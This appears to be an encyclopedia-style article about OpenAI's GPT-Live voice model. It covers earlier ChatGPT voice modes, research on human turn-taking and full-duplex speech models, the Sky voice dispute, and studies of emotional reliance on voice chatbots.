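# GPT-Live, the voice model behind ChatGPT Voice

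## How ChatGPT spoke before GPT-Live

GPT-Live is the family of voice models behind ChatGPT Voice, the feature that lets people speak with OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI began rolling it out on July 8, 2026. It can listen and speak at the same time, and it passes web searches and harder questions to a stronger text model while the conversation continues.

People had been talking to ChatGPT for almost three years when GPT‑Live came out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people use voice conversation or dictation each week, and it divides the company's voice systems into three designs. ChatGPT's original spoken mode, Standard Voice Mode, was a cascaded system, in which one model turns speech into text, another writes a reply, and a third reads the reply aloud. Advanced Voice Mode, which followed in 2024, used a turn-based model, which handles sound in a single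 network but replies only after the system has decided that the user has finished. The third design, a full-duplex model, takes in and produces audio at the same time.

The term "full-duplex" is used loosely. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than a dozen recent systems described as full-duplex, with quite different abilities. Some research models were full-duplex well before ChatGPT was. Neither of ChatGPT's older voice modes was, so both had to detect when a person had stopped talking. People are very good at this, and they mostly do it without waiting for silence.

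### How people take turns

In ordinary conversation, the next speaker typically starts about a fifth of a second after the last one stops. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers and colleagues, 2009) provides the best-known evidence. It timed responses in ten languages, some from small indigenous communities and some spoken by many millions. Speakers of all ten avoided talking over each other and kept silences short. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, a later overview, gives the mean delay in that sample as 208 milliseconds after a yes-or-no question, with averages ranging from 7 milliseconds for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers.

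The average gap between speakers depends on how it is measured, but it is well under a second in all the studies cited here. Stivers and colleagues counted nods and audible in-breaths as the start of a response, which shortens the gaps. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) lists figures from several studies, and those for English alone range from 236 to 480 milliseconds. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld later found an average of only 59 milliseconds across 24 languages, which *Human turn-taking development* reports alongside the figure from Stivers and colleagues.

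This is odd, because planning even one word takes 600 milliseconds or more. Levinson and Torreira calculate that a listener who waited for silence would need about 550 milliseconds to respond, even with replies already prepared. Consonants such as "p" and "t" contain silences of up to 180 milliseconds, so recognising that the speaker has stopped takes roughly 200 milliseconds. Choosing between two prepared replies takes about 350 more. Yet in the recordings they review, between 70 and 82 percent of speaker changes happen within 500 milliseconds. Most of the time, then, people must be predicting the end of the turn and preparing their answer before it comes.

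*Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023) describes a quiz experiment in which the decisive clue, "007", came either early or late in a question about a film character. Participants answered about 300 milliseconds sooner when the clue came early, so they had begun planning their answers before the question ended. Meyer adds that people don't always start planning as soon as they can, because planning and listening interfere with each other.

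Speakers also overlap, though briefly. Levinson and Torreira analysed 348 American telephone conversations, about 38 hours of talk. Around 30 percent of speaker changes involved some overlap, but both people were speaking at once for only 3.8 percent of the time. Of 200 overlaps they examined by hand, 73 percent involved a backchannel or a brief token of agreement. A backchannel is a short sound or word, such as "mhmm" or "yeah", that shows attention without claiming the turn. *Forgotten Little Words* (Knudsen, Creemers and Meyer, 2020) found that backchannels made up 19 percent of contributions in a set of Dutch conversations and 16 percent in a German set. The person speaking usually carries on after a backchannel.

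People also pause in the middle of their turns, which makes it hard for a machine to tell when they have finished. Levinson and Torreira cite measurements in which pauses within one person's speech were about 140 milliseconds longer than the gaps between speakers. *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training* (Sharon, Hacioglu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about two pauses of 400 milliseconds or more per turn in customer-service calls. A long silence therefore doesn't prove that someone has finished, and it may even suggest that they haven't.

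People read meaning into slow replies, since gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome answers. Levinson and Torreira give the example of a caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and answers his own question with "Probably not."

### Standard Voice Mode

OpenAI brought voice to ChatGPT on September 25, 2023, first for Plus and Enterprise subscribers using the phone app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) describes how Whisper, the company's speech recogniser, transcribed the user's words, and a new text-to-speech model read out the answer in one of five voices made with professional actors. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the text models that also answered typed questions, generated the answer from the transcript.

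Each step added delay. The system had to decide that the user had finished speaking, Whisper had to transcribe the speech, the language model had to write a reply, and the speech model had to turn the reply into sound. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives the average wait as 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. If the other steps were the same in both cases, the larger text model accounts for the extra 2.6 seconds.

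OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of the delay, but a similar system gives a rough idea. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (Skantze and Irfan, 2025) describes a robot head connected to Google's speech recogniser, GPT-3.5 and a commercial synthetic voice. In the exchange it illustrates, the robot started speaking almost 2.5 seconds after the user finished, and the synthetic voice took about one second of that.

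A good part of this delay came from running each stage only after the previous one had finished, which a cascade doesn't have to do. Skantze and Irfan built a second version that drafted replies while the user was still talking and discarded them if the sentence turned out differently than expected. It also used two models to predict when the user would finish speaking, one from the words and one from the sound. This version could sometimes answer within half a second, and the 39 adults who tried both versions significantly preferred it.

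The loss of tone is harder to fix, because the language model in the middle receives only text. If someone says "great, another meeting" once brightly and once with a sigh, the transcript is the same both times, so the model cannot tell the difference. OpenAI listed tone, multiple speakers and background noise among the things GPT-4 could not directly observe. The model also could not laugh, sing or express emotion, because it produced only text for another model to read aloud.

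### Advanced Voice Mode

GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced on May 13, 2024, removed the hand-offs. OpenAI trained one neural network on text, images and audio together. The same network took in the user's voice and produced the reply, so a sigh could now affect the response. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o could respond to audio in as little as 232 milliseconds, and in 320 milliseconds on average, close to human response times.

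Written transcripts were still produced, but as a by-product. In OpenAI's speech models for developers, a separate recogniser transcribes the user's speech, and OpenAI warns that the transcript may differ from the voice model's interpretation.

The May release covered text and images but not the new voice. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) pointed out in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* that choosing GPT-4o in the app did not yet bring the features from the demonstration. Those features arrived later that year as Advanced Voice Mode.

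Advanced Voice Mode was quicker and more expressive, but the conversation still ran in discrete turns. The user spoke, and the system waited for silence before the model answered. Users could interrupt the answer, which made the conversation feel less rigid than it was, but the system had trouble telling interruptions from other sounds. Agora's *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026) reports tests of ChatGPT's voice modes on an iPhone, with recorded speech played through an artificial mouth. Agora, which discloses that it sells networking for voice applications, ran only 30 trials per condition on one phone, but the pattern is fairly clear. Both older modes stopped for every deliberate interruption, but they also stopped for background speech, Advanced Voice Mode in 20 of 30 trials and Standard Voice Mode in all 30. Agora's engineers also noticed, without measuring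 it, that the older modes treated a murmured "mhmm", which people use to encourage a speaker to go on, as a new turn and changed the subject.

Agora's timings are also much slower than OpenAI's. Standard Voice Mode took about five seconds per turn. Advanced Voice Mode had a median of about 1.3 seconds, and its slowest tenth of replies took more than 2.3 seconds. OpenAI's 320 milliseconds from 2024 and Agora's 1.3 seconds from 2026 probably don't measure the same thing. Agora timed from the user's last sound to the first sound out of the phone, which includes delays from the network and the app, and the silence the system waited through before it started.

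### Turn detection by silence

That last wait was an unavoidable result of choosing to detect the end of a turn by silence. The simplest form of turn detection ends the turn once the user's voice has stayed below a certain loudness for a set time. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, a guide for developers who build on its voice models, describes this as the default method and uses 500 milliseconds in its example. The guide does not cover the ChatGPT app, whose setting may have differed, but OpenAI says Advanced Voice Mode also relied on silence.

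A user might say "I'd like to book a table for", pause for 700 milliseconds to count the guests, and continue with "six people on Friday". If the system ends a turn after 500 milliseconds of silence, the model starts answering before she has given the number of guests or the day. If it takes GPT-4o's average of 320 milliseconds to produce sound, its reply would begin 820 milliseconds after she paused, just after she started speaking again. The system can treat her voice as an interruption and drop the reply, but it has already split her sentence into two turns.

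A longer limit solves this but creates another problem. The table applies the same 320 milliseconds to three limits. Lu and colleagues give about 300 milliseconds as the standard limit in older cascaded systems, while *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025) gives a usual range of 500 to 1,000 milliseconds.

| Silence limit | During the 700 ms pause | Wait after a finished turn |
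|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | The turn ends, and the reply starts before she resumes | 620 ms |
| 500 ms | The turn ends, and the reply is due just after she resumes | 820 ms |
| 1,000 ms | The turn stays open, and she finishes her sentence | 1,320 ms |

Raising the silence limit from 500 to 1,000 milliseconds lets the speaker finish the sentence, but it adds half a second to every reply, including replies to people who never hesitate. A limit short enough to match the 200-millisecond gap between turns in human conversation would interrupt nearly every thoughtful pause. No single limit both prevents interruptions and keeps replies fast. Noise adds to the problem because a detector that relies on loudness can't distinguish a passing car from a word. Raising the loudness threshold helps in a noisy room, but the detector may then miss quiet speakers.

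OpenAI also offers developers a second method, which estimates from the user's words whether the thought is complete. It waits longer after a trailing "uhhm", for example, though this may slow the replies, according to OpenAI's reference page on server events. Words alone can also leave it unclear whether someone has finished. In an example from Skantze and Irfan, someone orders a burger, then adds fries, then a milkshake, and the order could have ended after any of the three.

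Sharon and colleagues found that a detector's performance depends heavily on its training data. They trained one copy of a small model on 10,000 stretches of real call-centre conversation and another on 10,000 single utterances addressed to machines. On new call-centre speech, the version trained on single utterances fired too early 71.5 percent of the time. The version trained on conversation still cut in on about one turn in five (19.1 percent), with a typical delay of 190 milliseconds when it was right.

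### An older model behind the voice

Advanced Voice Mode also lacked access to OpenAI's latest text models. Willison (2026) wrote in April 2026 that ChatGPT's voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff when he asked, and he called it a model of the GPT-4o era. A model's statement about its own training is weak evidence, but Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives acknowledged this lack of access as a limitation for users. People who typed their questions had GPT-5.5 by then.

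The likely reason is the design. In a cascade, OpenAI can replace the text model separately. Its July 2026 demonstration of Standard Voice Mode ran a current model, GPT-5.5 Instant, inside a design from 2023. In Advanced Voice Mode, the same network handled both knowledge and speech, so a better text model didn't help voice users until OpenAI also trained a better audio model. Web search could supply recent facts, but it could not improve the model's reasoning.

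Many users seem not to have known about this. Willison thought people would naturally assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one available. He quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called Advanced Voice Mode "slightly orphaned" and contrasted its blunders on very simple questions with OpenAI's best paid coding model, which could work alone on a program for an hour. Willison (2026) wrote in July that he had mostly given up on voice because the old model was too weak to brainstorm with. Both older modes were still available when GPT-Live arrived, and users choosing between them got either a current model that took five seconds to answer and could not hear tone of voice, or a quicker and more expressive one whose knowledge stopped in 2024.

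## Research on models that listen while they speak

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-Live's architecture. Other researchers have published several full-duplex designs that explain in detail how a model can listen and talk at the same time, but GPT-Live may work differently.

### Short chunks instead of turns

Turn-based and full-duplex models do much the same thing on different timescales. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *D2*, a paper from October, describe both with one formula. They divide a conversation into numbered units. In unit i, Xᵢ stands for the user's audio and Yᵢ for the model's output. Hᵢ is the history, which contains all the audio and output from earlier units. The probability of the model's whole side of the conversation, given the user's side, is a product with one factor per unit:

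p(Y₁, …, Yₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ) = p(Y₁ | X₁, H₁) × p(Y₂ | X₂, H₂) × … × p(Yₙ | Xₙ, Hₙ)

At each step, in other words, the model produces an output from the latest piece of user audio and everything that came before it.

For a turn-based model, a unit is a whole turn. X₁ might be a twelve-second question and Y₁ the complete answer. The model can't start on Y₁ until X₁ is complete, so the system first has to detect the end of the question. For a full-duplex model, a unit is a short chunk of fixed length, and the next chunk comes whether or not anyone has finished speaking. The model outputs either speech or silence for each chunk, so the system doesn't need a separate signal that the turn is over.

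Chang and colleagues write the length of a chunk as k × Δ, where k is the number of frames in the chunk and Δ is the length of one frame of encoded audio. Moshi, a French model from 2024, uses one 80-millisecond frame per chunk. MiniCPM-o 4.5, a more recent model, uses ten 100-millisecond frames, so it updates once per second.

The D2 method turns an existing turn-based model into a full-duplex one by retraining it on short chunks. In use, the system runs a loop:

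1. It records one chunk of the user's audio.
2. It adds this chunk to the history, together with the sound the model itself produced in the previous chunk.
3. The model generates the next chunk of output.
4. The system plays that output while it records the next chunk from the user.

Shorter chunks make the model answer faster but also make it more likely to speak when the user has only paused. Chang and colleagues tried five chunk lengths with Qwen3-Omni, a turn-based model from Alibaba. With 80-millisecond chunks, the converted model took 521 milliseconds to answer after the user finished, compared with 1.38 seconds with 1,040-millisecond chunks. But it stayed silent through only 21.3 percent of the pauses in the middle of a user's speech with the short chunks, compared with 61.6 percent with the long ones. Full-duplex operation removes the fixed silence limit of the older systems, but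 it doesn't by itself enable the model to distinguish a pause from the end of a turn.

### Moshi

Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris, presented Moshi on July 3, 2024, seven weeks after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice. The Decoder's *Kyutai releases Moshi an open source conversational AI assistant* reports that a team of eight built it in six months. Kyutai published the model's weights and a technical report in September. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as the first full-duplex spoken language model to run in real time. An earlier research model, dGSLM, also handled two speakers in parallel but couldn't hold a live conversation.

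A language model works on tokens, which are items from a fixed list, so Moshi first turns sound into tokens. Its Mimi component cuts the audio into frames of 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 frames per second, and describes each frame with eight tokens. Each token has 2,048 possible values, or 11 bits, so one second of sound takes 12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits. The first token of each frame mostly carries the linguistic content, and the other seven carry acoustic detail, such as the sound of the voice.

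That makes 100 tokens per second, while the same speech written as text needs only three or four. Generating that many one by one with a large model would be too slow for live conversation, so Kyutai divided the work between two networks. The larger one, built from Kyutai's own 7-billion-parameter text model, runs once per frame and condenses the conversation so far into a list of numbers. A much smaller network uses those numbers to produce the next frame's tokens one at a time.

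Moshi's full-duplex ability comes from the way it arranges these tokens. Each frame has 17 of them: eight for the user's audio, eight for Moshi's own audio, and one for text. Because each speaker has a separate stream, both can talk in the same frame, and nothing in the data marks where one turn ends and another begins. During training, Moshi learns to predict both streams. In live use, the system replaces the predictions for the user with the real audio from the microphone. Moshi generates its own stream continuously, and while the user talks, that stream usually contains tokens that decode to near-silence.

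The text token helps Moshi say something sensible. It holds the words Moshi is about to speak, and it comes first in the frame, so the sound follows the text. Since speech has far fewer words than frames, about 65 percent of the text tokens in English conversation are padding. Défossez and colleagues call the stream of text tokens the "Inner Monologue". It covers only Moshi's words, because Moshi doesn't transcribe the user.

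Adding the text stream made a large difference. On three sets of spoken questions, Défossez and colleagues compared Moshi with a version that had no text stream, and with the text model it grew out of:

| Questions | Moshi without text stream | Moshi | Text model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 9.2% | 26.6% | 32.3% |
| Llama Questions | 21.0% | 62.3% | 75.0% |
| TriviaQA | 7.3% | 22.8% | 56.4% |

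Moshi still answered fewer questions correctly than the text model it was built on, especially on TriviaQA. Défossez and colleagues attributed part of the gap to long or unusually structured questions, which were rare in the conversations they used for training.

Moshi's shortest possible delay is 160 milliseconds. It needs 80 milliseconds to take in a frame, and another 80 because the acoustic tokens trail the first token by one frame. In practice, Kyutai reports about 200 milliseconds, close to the average gap between human speakers. This figure covers only the time the system needs to react. How long a user waits also depends on when the model starts to speak, and later results for that wait differ. Chang and colleagues measured 615 milliseconds, while Zhou, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptDuplex*, give 265 for the same benchmark. In the pause test by Chang and colleagues, Moshi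 started talking in every pause.

To learn how one person reacts while another is talking, such a model needs recordings with each speaker on a separate track, but most audio mixes all speakers into one. Kyutai started with 7 million hours of ordinary audio and used software to separate the speakers, but the resulting tracks had no overlapping speech, and the listener was always completely silent. To get real overlaps, it used Fisher, a collection of 2,000 hours of telephone calls from the early 2000s with each caller on a separate channel. Finally, Kyutai generated more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation to teach Moshi to be an assistant. In some of these conversations, it added a faint, delayed copy of Moshi's voice to the user's audio, because a microphone that stays on also picks up the loudspeaker.

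### Two seconds of conversation

The table below continues the earlier restaurant booking as an invented example, split into chunks of 320 milliseconds, one of the lengths Chang and colleagues tested. It starts at the word "for" in "a table for", after which the caller pauses for 700 milliseconds and then says "six on Friday". The output produced from each chunk plays during the next one.

| Chunk | Time | User's audio | Model's output |
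|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–320 ms | "for" | Silence |
| 2 | 320–640 ms | Pause | Silence |
| 3 | 640–960 ms | Pause | "Mhmm" |
| 4 | 960–1,280 ms | Pause until 1,020 ms, then "six" | Silence |
| 5 | 1,280–1,600 ms | "on Fri-" | Silence |
| 6 | 1,600–1,920 ms | "-day", ending at 1,800 ms | Silence |
| 7 | 1,920–2,240 ms | Quiet | "What time", the start of a reply |

After chunk 2, the model has heard 320 milliseconds of silence, enough to trigger the shortest silence limit discussed earlier. But "a table for" is obviously unfinished, so the best output is more silence. After chunk 3, the model produces a backchannel, "mhmm". By the time it plays, the caller has started saying "six", so they briefly overlap. The model takes in "six" as usual, along with a record of its own "mhmm", and goes silent again.

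After chunk 6, the caller's sentence could be complete, but she might still add a time. One more quiet chunk makes it likely that she has finished. If the model needs no time to compute the reply, it starts at 2,240 milliseconds, 440 milliseconds after her last word. The older design would have taken more than a second to reply if its silence limit were long enough to avoid interrupting her earlier pause.

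Real models often get chunk 2 wrong. At this chunk length, the converted Qwen3-Omni stayed silent through only about a quarter of the pauses in the benchmark. Whether a model behaves like the one in the table depends on how it was trained.

### Separate controllers and learned timing

Some full-duplex systems control the timing of speech outside the model that produces it. Lu and colleagues sort systems into four levels by where the decision to speak takes place.

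At level 0, a separate controller decides when the language model answers. FireRedChat, a 2025 system from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, has one component that picks out the user's voice from other sounds and another that judges whether the user has finished. A third then signals the language model to answer. The developers can test and replace each part separately, and FireRedChat can ignore a stranger talking in the background. But the language model starts only after that signal, and Lu and colleagues estimate that this makes it hard to answer in less than about 500 milliseconds. FireRedChat's typical delay was 2.34 seconds.

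At level 1, the controller is a small network that reads the language model's internal state, so it can use the model's understanding of the conversation. Alibaba's MinMo works this way, with a practical delay of about 800 milliseconds. Level 2 systems have no controller. Moshi is at this level because it predicts both silence and speech as tokens. Level 3 would combine both speakers in one continuous internal representation, but nobody has published such a system.

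The level numbers don't rank the systems by quality. Researchers were still building new level 0 systems in 2025 and 2026, partly because a separate controller is easier to add and inspect.

At level 2, the model itself contains information about timing. In *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026) connected two copies of Moshi and had them act out 2,880 calls about medical appointments. A small network given only one copy's internal state could predict the end of a stretch of speech before it came, whether that copy was speaking or listening. The calls were all quite similar, which the researchers acknowledge probably made prediction easier. When the researchers made the token for silence slightly less likely, the copies started speaking earlier.

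Zhou and colleagues did the same with their own model, AdaptDuplex, which outputs a "listen" or "speak" token at the start of every chunk. Making "speak" more likely cut the response time after an interruption from 0.42 to 0.33 seconds, but made the model worse at ignoring backchannels and background speech. The old silence limit had a similar trade-off, although the model can now also use the words and the tone.

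Lu and colleagues compare what systems do from moment to moment using five states: idle, listening, speaking, waiting through a hesitation, and both parties talking at once. If the user makes a sound while the system is speaking, the system enters the last of these states. It should then move to listening if the sound was an interruption, or return to speaking if it was "mhmm". A turn-based system moves to listening in both cases, which is why the older ChatGPT voice modes stopped for background speech.

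The survey's main finding is that systems do less than their architectures allow, a shortfall Lu and colleagues call the "realization gap". All the level 2 systems could in principle reach all five states. But Mini-Omni2 responds to an interruption only if the user says a particular command, while OmniFlatten, which has a similar design, reportedly keeps talking through a backchannel. None of the systems could sustain a long stretch in which both sides talk.

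Lu and colleagues attribute the models' missing abilities to their training data. Public recordings with a separate channel for each speaker total only about 5,000 hours, and none contain long stretches of simultaneous speech. The missing abilities match what the data lacks, which suggests a link. But the survey can't show that more data would supply those abilities, because it compares systems that differ in many ways and relies heavily on their developers' claims.

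### Training the timing separately

An experiment in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that how a model learns from recorded conversations matters as much as having the recordings. In recordings like Fisher, strangers chat on the phone with natural timing, but they don't talk like helpful assistants, and a model that learns to imitate them also picks up their small talk. The paper's method, DuplexPO, uses the recordings only to teach the model when to speak.

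Li and colleagues began with a full-duplex model that they had already trained as an assistant, mostly on synthetic speech. It worked in 80-millisecond frames and was built around a text model with 7 billion parameters. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different behaviours and training strengthens the ones that score well. They used recordings from Fisher and Seamless, a newer collection with more questions and answers. In each recording, the model took the place of one speaker.

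Training concentrated on short windows around the moments that matter, such as the start of a turn, a backchannel or an interruption. A window ran from one second before the human speaker's contribution to two seconds after it. The model received the real conversation up to that point and generated four different continuations. A formula then scored each continuation on four aspects of its timing:

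- **Starting a turn:** The score was highest if the model began when the human had begun. It fell off as exp(−τ²/2σ²), where τ is the error in seconds and σ sets the tolerance. The tolerance was smaller for starting early than for starting late.
- **Backchannels:** The model got full marks for a sound within the interval of the human's backchannel, and fewer the further away it was.
- **Yielding:** The model lost points if it kept talking after the user interrupted.
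- **Bad habits:** It also lost points for patterns such as missing its turn or stretching a backchannel into a speech.

Training gave no reward for the words themselves. It then compared each continuation's score with the average of the four. If the scores were 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the average would be 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation would give about +1.2, +0.6, −0.3 and −1.5. Training would then make the first two continuations more likely and the other two less likely. A penalty for moving too far from the model's previous behaviour helped preserve what it had already learned.

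Li and colleagues compared the result with two other versions of the same model: a baseline that was not trained on the human conversations, and an imitation version that was trained to reproduce them in the ordinary way. They also tested Moshi and PersonaPlex, a full-duplex model from Nvidia that lets developers set its voice and role. The first three columns of results come from Fisher conversations held out of training, and the last comes from a benchmark of hesitant speech.

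| Model | Average error in starting time | Turns ended on time | Backchannels ended on time | Response delay, hesitant speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 1.99 s | 76.5% | 66.7% | 0.44 s |
| PersonaPlex | 1.50 s | 80.3% | 69.2% | 1.41 s |
| Baseline | 0.98 s | 92.1% | 57.1% | 7.33 s |
| Imitation | 1.14 s | 78.9% | 57.1% | 14.24 s |
| DuplexPO | 0.69 s | 98.7% | 100% | 0.24 s |

Training the model to imitate human conversations made its timing worse on most measures, while reinforcement learning on the same conversations improved it on all of them. The pattern was the same on Seamless, where the average starting error was 1.22 seconds for the baseline, 1.34 for imitation and 1.03 for DuplexPO. The model's scores on knowledge tests also rose, from 72.0 to 75.3 percent on Llama Questions and slightly on all seven others.

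On hesitant speech, DuplexPO began speaking over the user's voice in only 5 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for Moshi and 15 percent for PersonaPlex. These rates look so low partly because the measure leaves out replies that begin while the user is pausing. A model that starts talking during a pause and stops before the user resumes can still get a perfect score, even though a person would find it annoying.

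Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model, compare DuplexPO with the baseline using timestamped transcripts. The comparison involved no audio or human listeners. Gemini preferred DuplexPO in 20 of 26 Fisher conversations and 264 of 383 from Seamless. The researchers also checked that Gemini was sensitive to timing by shifting the voice model's speech by one second in otherwise identical transcripts. Gemini preferred the original timing in 21 of 26 cases when the speech came too early and in 18 of 26 when it came too late.

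### A talker and a thinker

Full-duplex models have tended to do worse than turn-based ones on tests of knowledge. Qwen3-Omni scored 86.8 on VoiceBench, a collection of spoken tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. After Chang and colleagues converted it to a full-duplex model that works in 80-millisecond chunks, it scored 70.1, still far better than PersonaPlex at 32.7 and Moshi at 30.0. Qwen3-Omni's largest drop was in following precise instructions, from 80.7 to 37.2.

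Li and colleagues argue that this trade-off isn't fundamental, since their model's timing improved without any loss of knowledge. But their baseline was already full-duplex, so the experiment didn't measure how much capability a model loses when it is made full-duplex. A model that has to produce sound every 80 milliseconds also can't stop for ten seconds to work through a hard problem.

One way around this is to divide the work between a part that talks and a part that thinks. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, from 2025, is split this way. Lu and colleagues describe its Thinker as a text model that generates the answer, and its Talker as a component that turns the Thinker's internal state into speech while the text is still coming. Alibaba didn't present the model as full-duplex. The two parts also work on the same reply at the same time, so the Talker can't chat with the user while the Thinker spends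 a minute on something else. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, also paired a talker with a thinker in TML-Interaction-Small.

Other researchers have connected full-duplex models to outside sources of knowledge. Moshi-RAG, a 2026 extension of Moshi, looks up information in the background during a conversation. *Context Spanning*, a September 2026 paper, proposes a framework for a full-duplex speech model to communicate with a separate language model.

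Zhou and colleagues describe the process most concretely. Their model, AdaptDuplex, from the Chinese education company Zuoyebang, is built on Qwen3-Omni and works in chunks of 0.48 to 0.96 seconds. In any chunk, it can output a token that sends a request to an outside model or tool. In one example, it outputs "speak", then the request token, then the words "Let me check." The conversation continues while the outside model or tool runs. When the result is ready, the system adds it to the conversation history at the next chunk boundary, and the speech model can use it from then on.

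AdaptDuplex can run four such requests at once and can cancel any of them, for instance if the user changes their mind. If a request fails, the system reports the failure to the speech model, which can then tell the user. But Zhou and colleagues ran their conversation benchmarks without any outside model attached. The scores show that AdaptDuplex can often manage the timing of a conversation, but they don't measure how well it would bring a late answer back into one.

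## Early warnings about lifelike voices, 2024 and 2025

On May 13, 2024, OpenAI employees talked with GPT-4o in a live demonstration, and it answered in a playful, sometimes flirtatious voice called Sky. Michigan Public's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024) reports that many people compared it to Johansson's voice in *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invited the comparison by posting "Her" on X. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, denied that the company had based any voice on the film and said the model was only reacting to how people spoke to it.

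OpenAI withdrew Sky six days after the demonstration. The dispute was mostly about whose voice it was, but the comparison with *Her* also raised the question of whether people would become attached to such a voice.

### The dispute over Sky

In the *Statement from Scarlett Johansson on OpenAI's use of the Sky*, Johansson said that Altman asked her in September 2023 to become a voice of ChatGPT. She said he thought her voice would comfort people who were uneasy about AI and help bridge the gap between technology companies and creative people. She declined for personal reasons. Altman contacted her team again two days before the demonstration, and OpenAI went ahead before the two could speak. She said that even her closest friends couldn't tell Sky's voice from hers. Her lawyers sent OpenAI two letters asking how it had made the voice.

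OpenAI agrees that it made both offers, but its *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) dates the second to May 10, three days before the demonstration. It says Sky was voiced by a different actress using her natural speaking voice. In its timeline, OpenAI put out a casting call in May 2023, received applications from more than 400 actors in under a week, and recorded the five it chose in June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson on September 11, about her becoming a sixth voice. He later apologised for not communicating better, but said OpenAI never intended Sky to resemble her.

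If these dates are right, OpenAI can't have hired Sky's actress as a substitute after Johansson refused. The dates don't show whether anyone involved in the casting had the film in mind, and OpenAI withheld the actress's name to protect her privacy. Sky had been one of Standard Voice Mode's voices from the start, but it could sing and flirt only with GPT-4o.

Visar Berisha, who studies speech technology at Arizona State University, was more concerned about the effect on users. He said that people perceive sincerity, joy or concern in a voice, that this deepens their connection to the machine, and that such conversations could become addictive. He made this prediction before OpenAI released the new voice to the public.

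### What OpenAI noticed in testing

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), which reports the model's safety tests, warns that GPT-4o's audio abilities may make people more likely to attribute human characteristics to it. During early testing, some users spoke to the model in ways that suggested they were forming a connection with it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats OpenAI's example of such language, "This is our last day together."

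The system card also warns about misplaced trust. Language models sometimes make false statements, which people may believe more readily in a convincing human voice. A model that completes tasks and remembers personal details could also lead people to rely on it too much. One form of overreliance is emotional reliance, which means depending on an AI for emotional support in a way that harms a person's wellbeing or takes the place of other people.

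These observations came from OpenAI staff and from red teamers, people who deliberately look for a model's faults. Someone who says goodbye to a chatbot in that way may be attached to it or just joking. OpenAI called for research, including independent studies, with a wider range of users.

### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies in March 2025. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes the first, an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations, none of which were read by a human. A language model first checked each conversation for five broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and dependence. When it found one, it looked for more specific signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The model worked from transcripts,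 so it missed anything that people expressed only through tone.

In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations from late 2024, most of these signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. They were slightly more common in Standard Voice Mode than in the more expressive Advanced Voice Mode, though the opposite would be more likely if lifelike voices were the main cause. Phang and colleagues suggest that people may not have got used to the newer mode yet. The higher rates in voice conversations could also be because people prefer to speak when they have something personal to discuss.

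The main analysis compared heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of its users. People counted as heavy users once they had ranked among the mode's top 1,000 users by messages sent on any one day. Heavy users showed every sign more often, and some signs more than twice as often. But even among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, most people showed most signs rarely or never. The signs were common only among the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the rates stayed level or fell for most users but rose for a small group.

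Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 replies to a survey. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of each group did. People who considered it a friend also showed more signs of emotion in their conversations. The survey probably missed many people who mainly used voice, because it appeared only on ChatGPT's website and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

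### A month of text or voice

The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial, so it could test whether voice itself made a difference. Its analysis included 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each was assigned to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Both voices used Advanced Voice Mode, with written instructions that made the neutral one more professional and emotionally distant than usual and the other more engaging.

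The researchers also varied the topic. Some participants received personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, others received practical ones, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. The three modes and three kinds of topic made nine groups of about 109 people each.

Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, contact with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it, both from 1 to 5. The starting values for loneliness and social contact came from before the trial, and those for dependence and problematic use came from the end of the first week.

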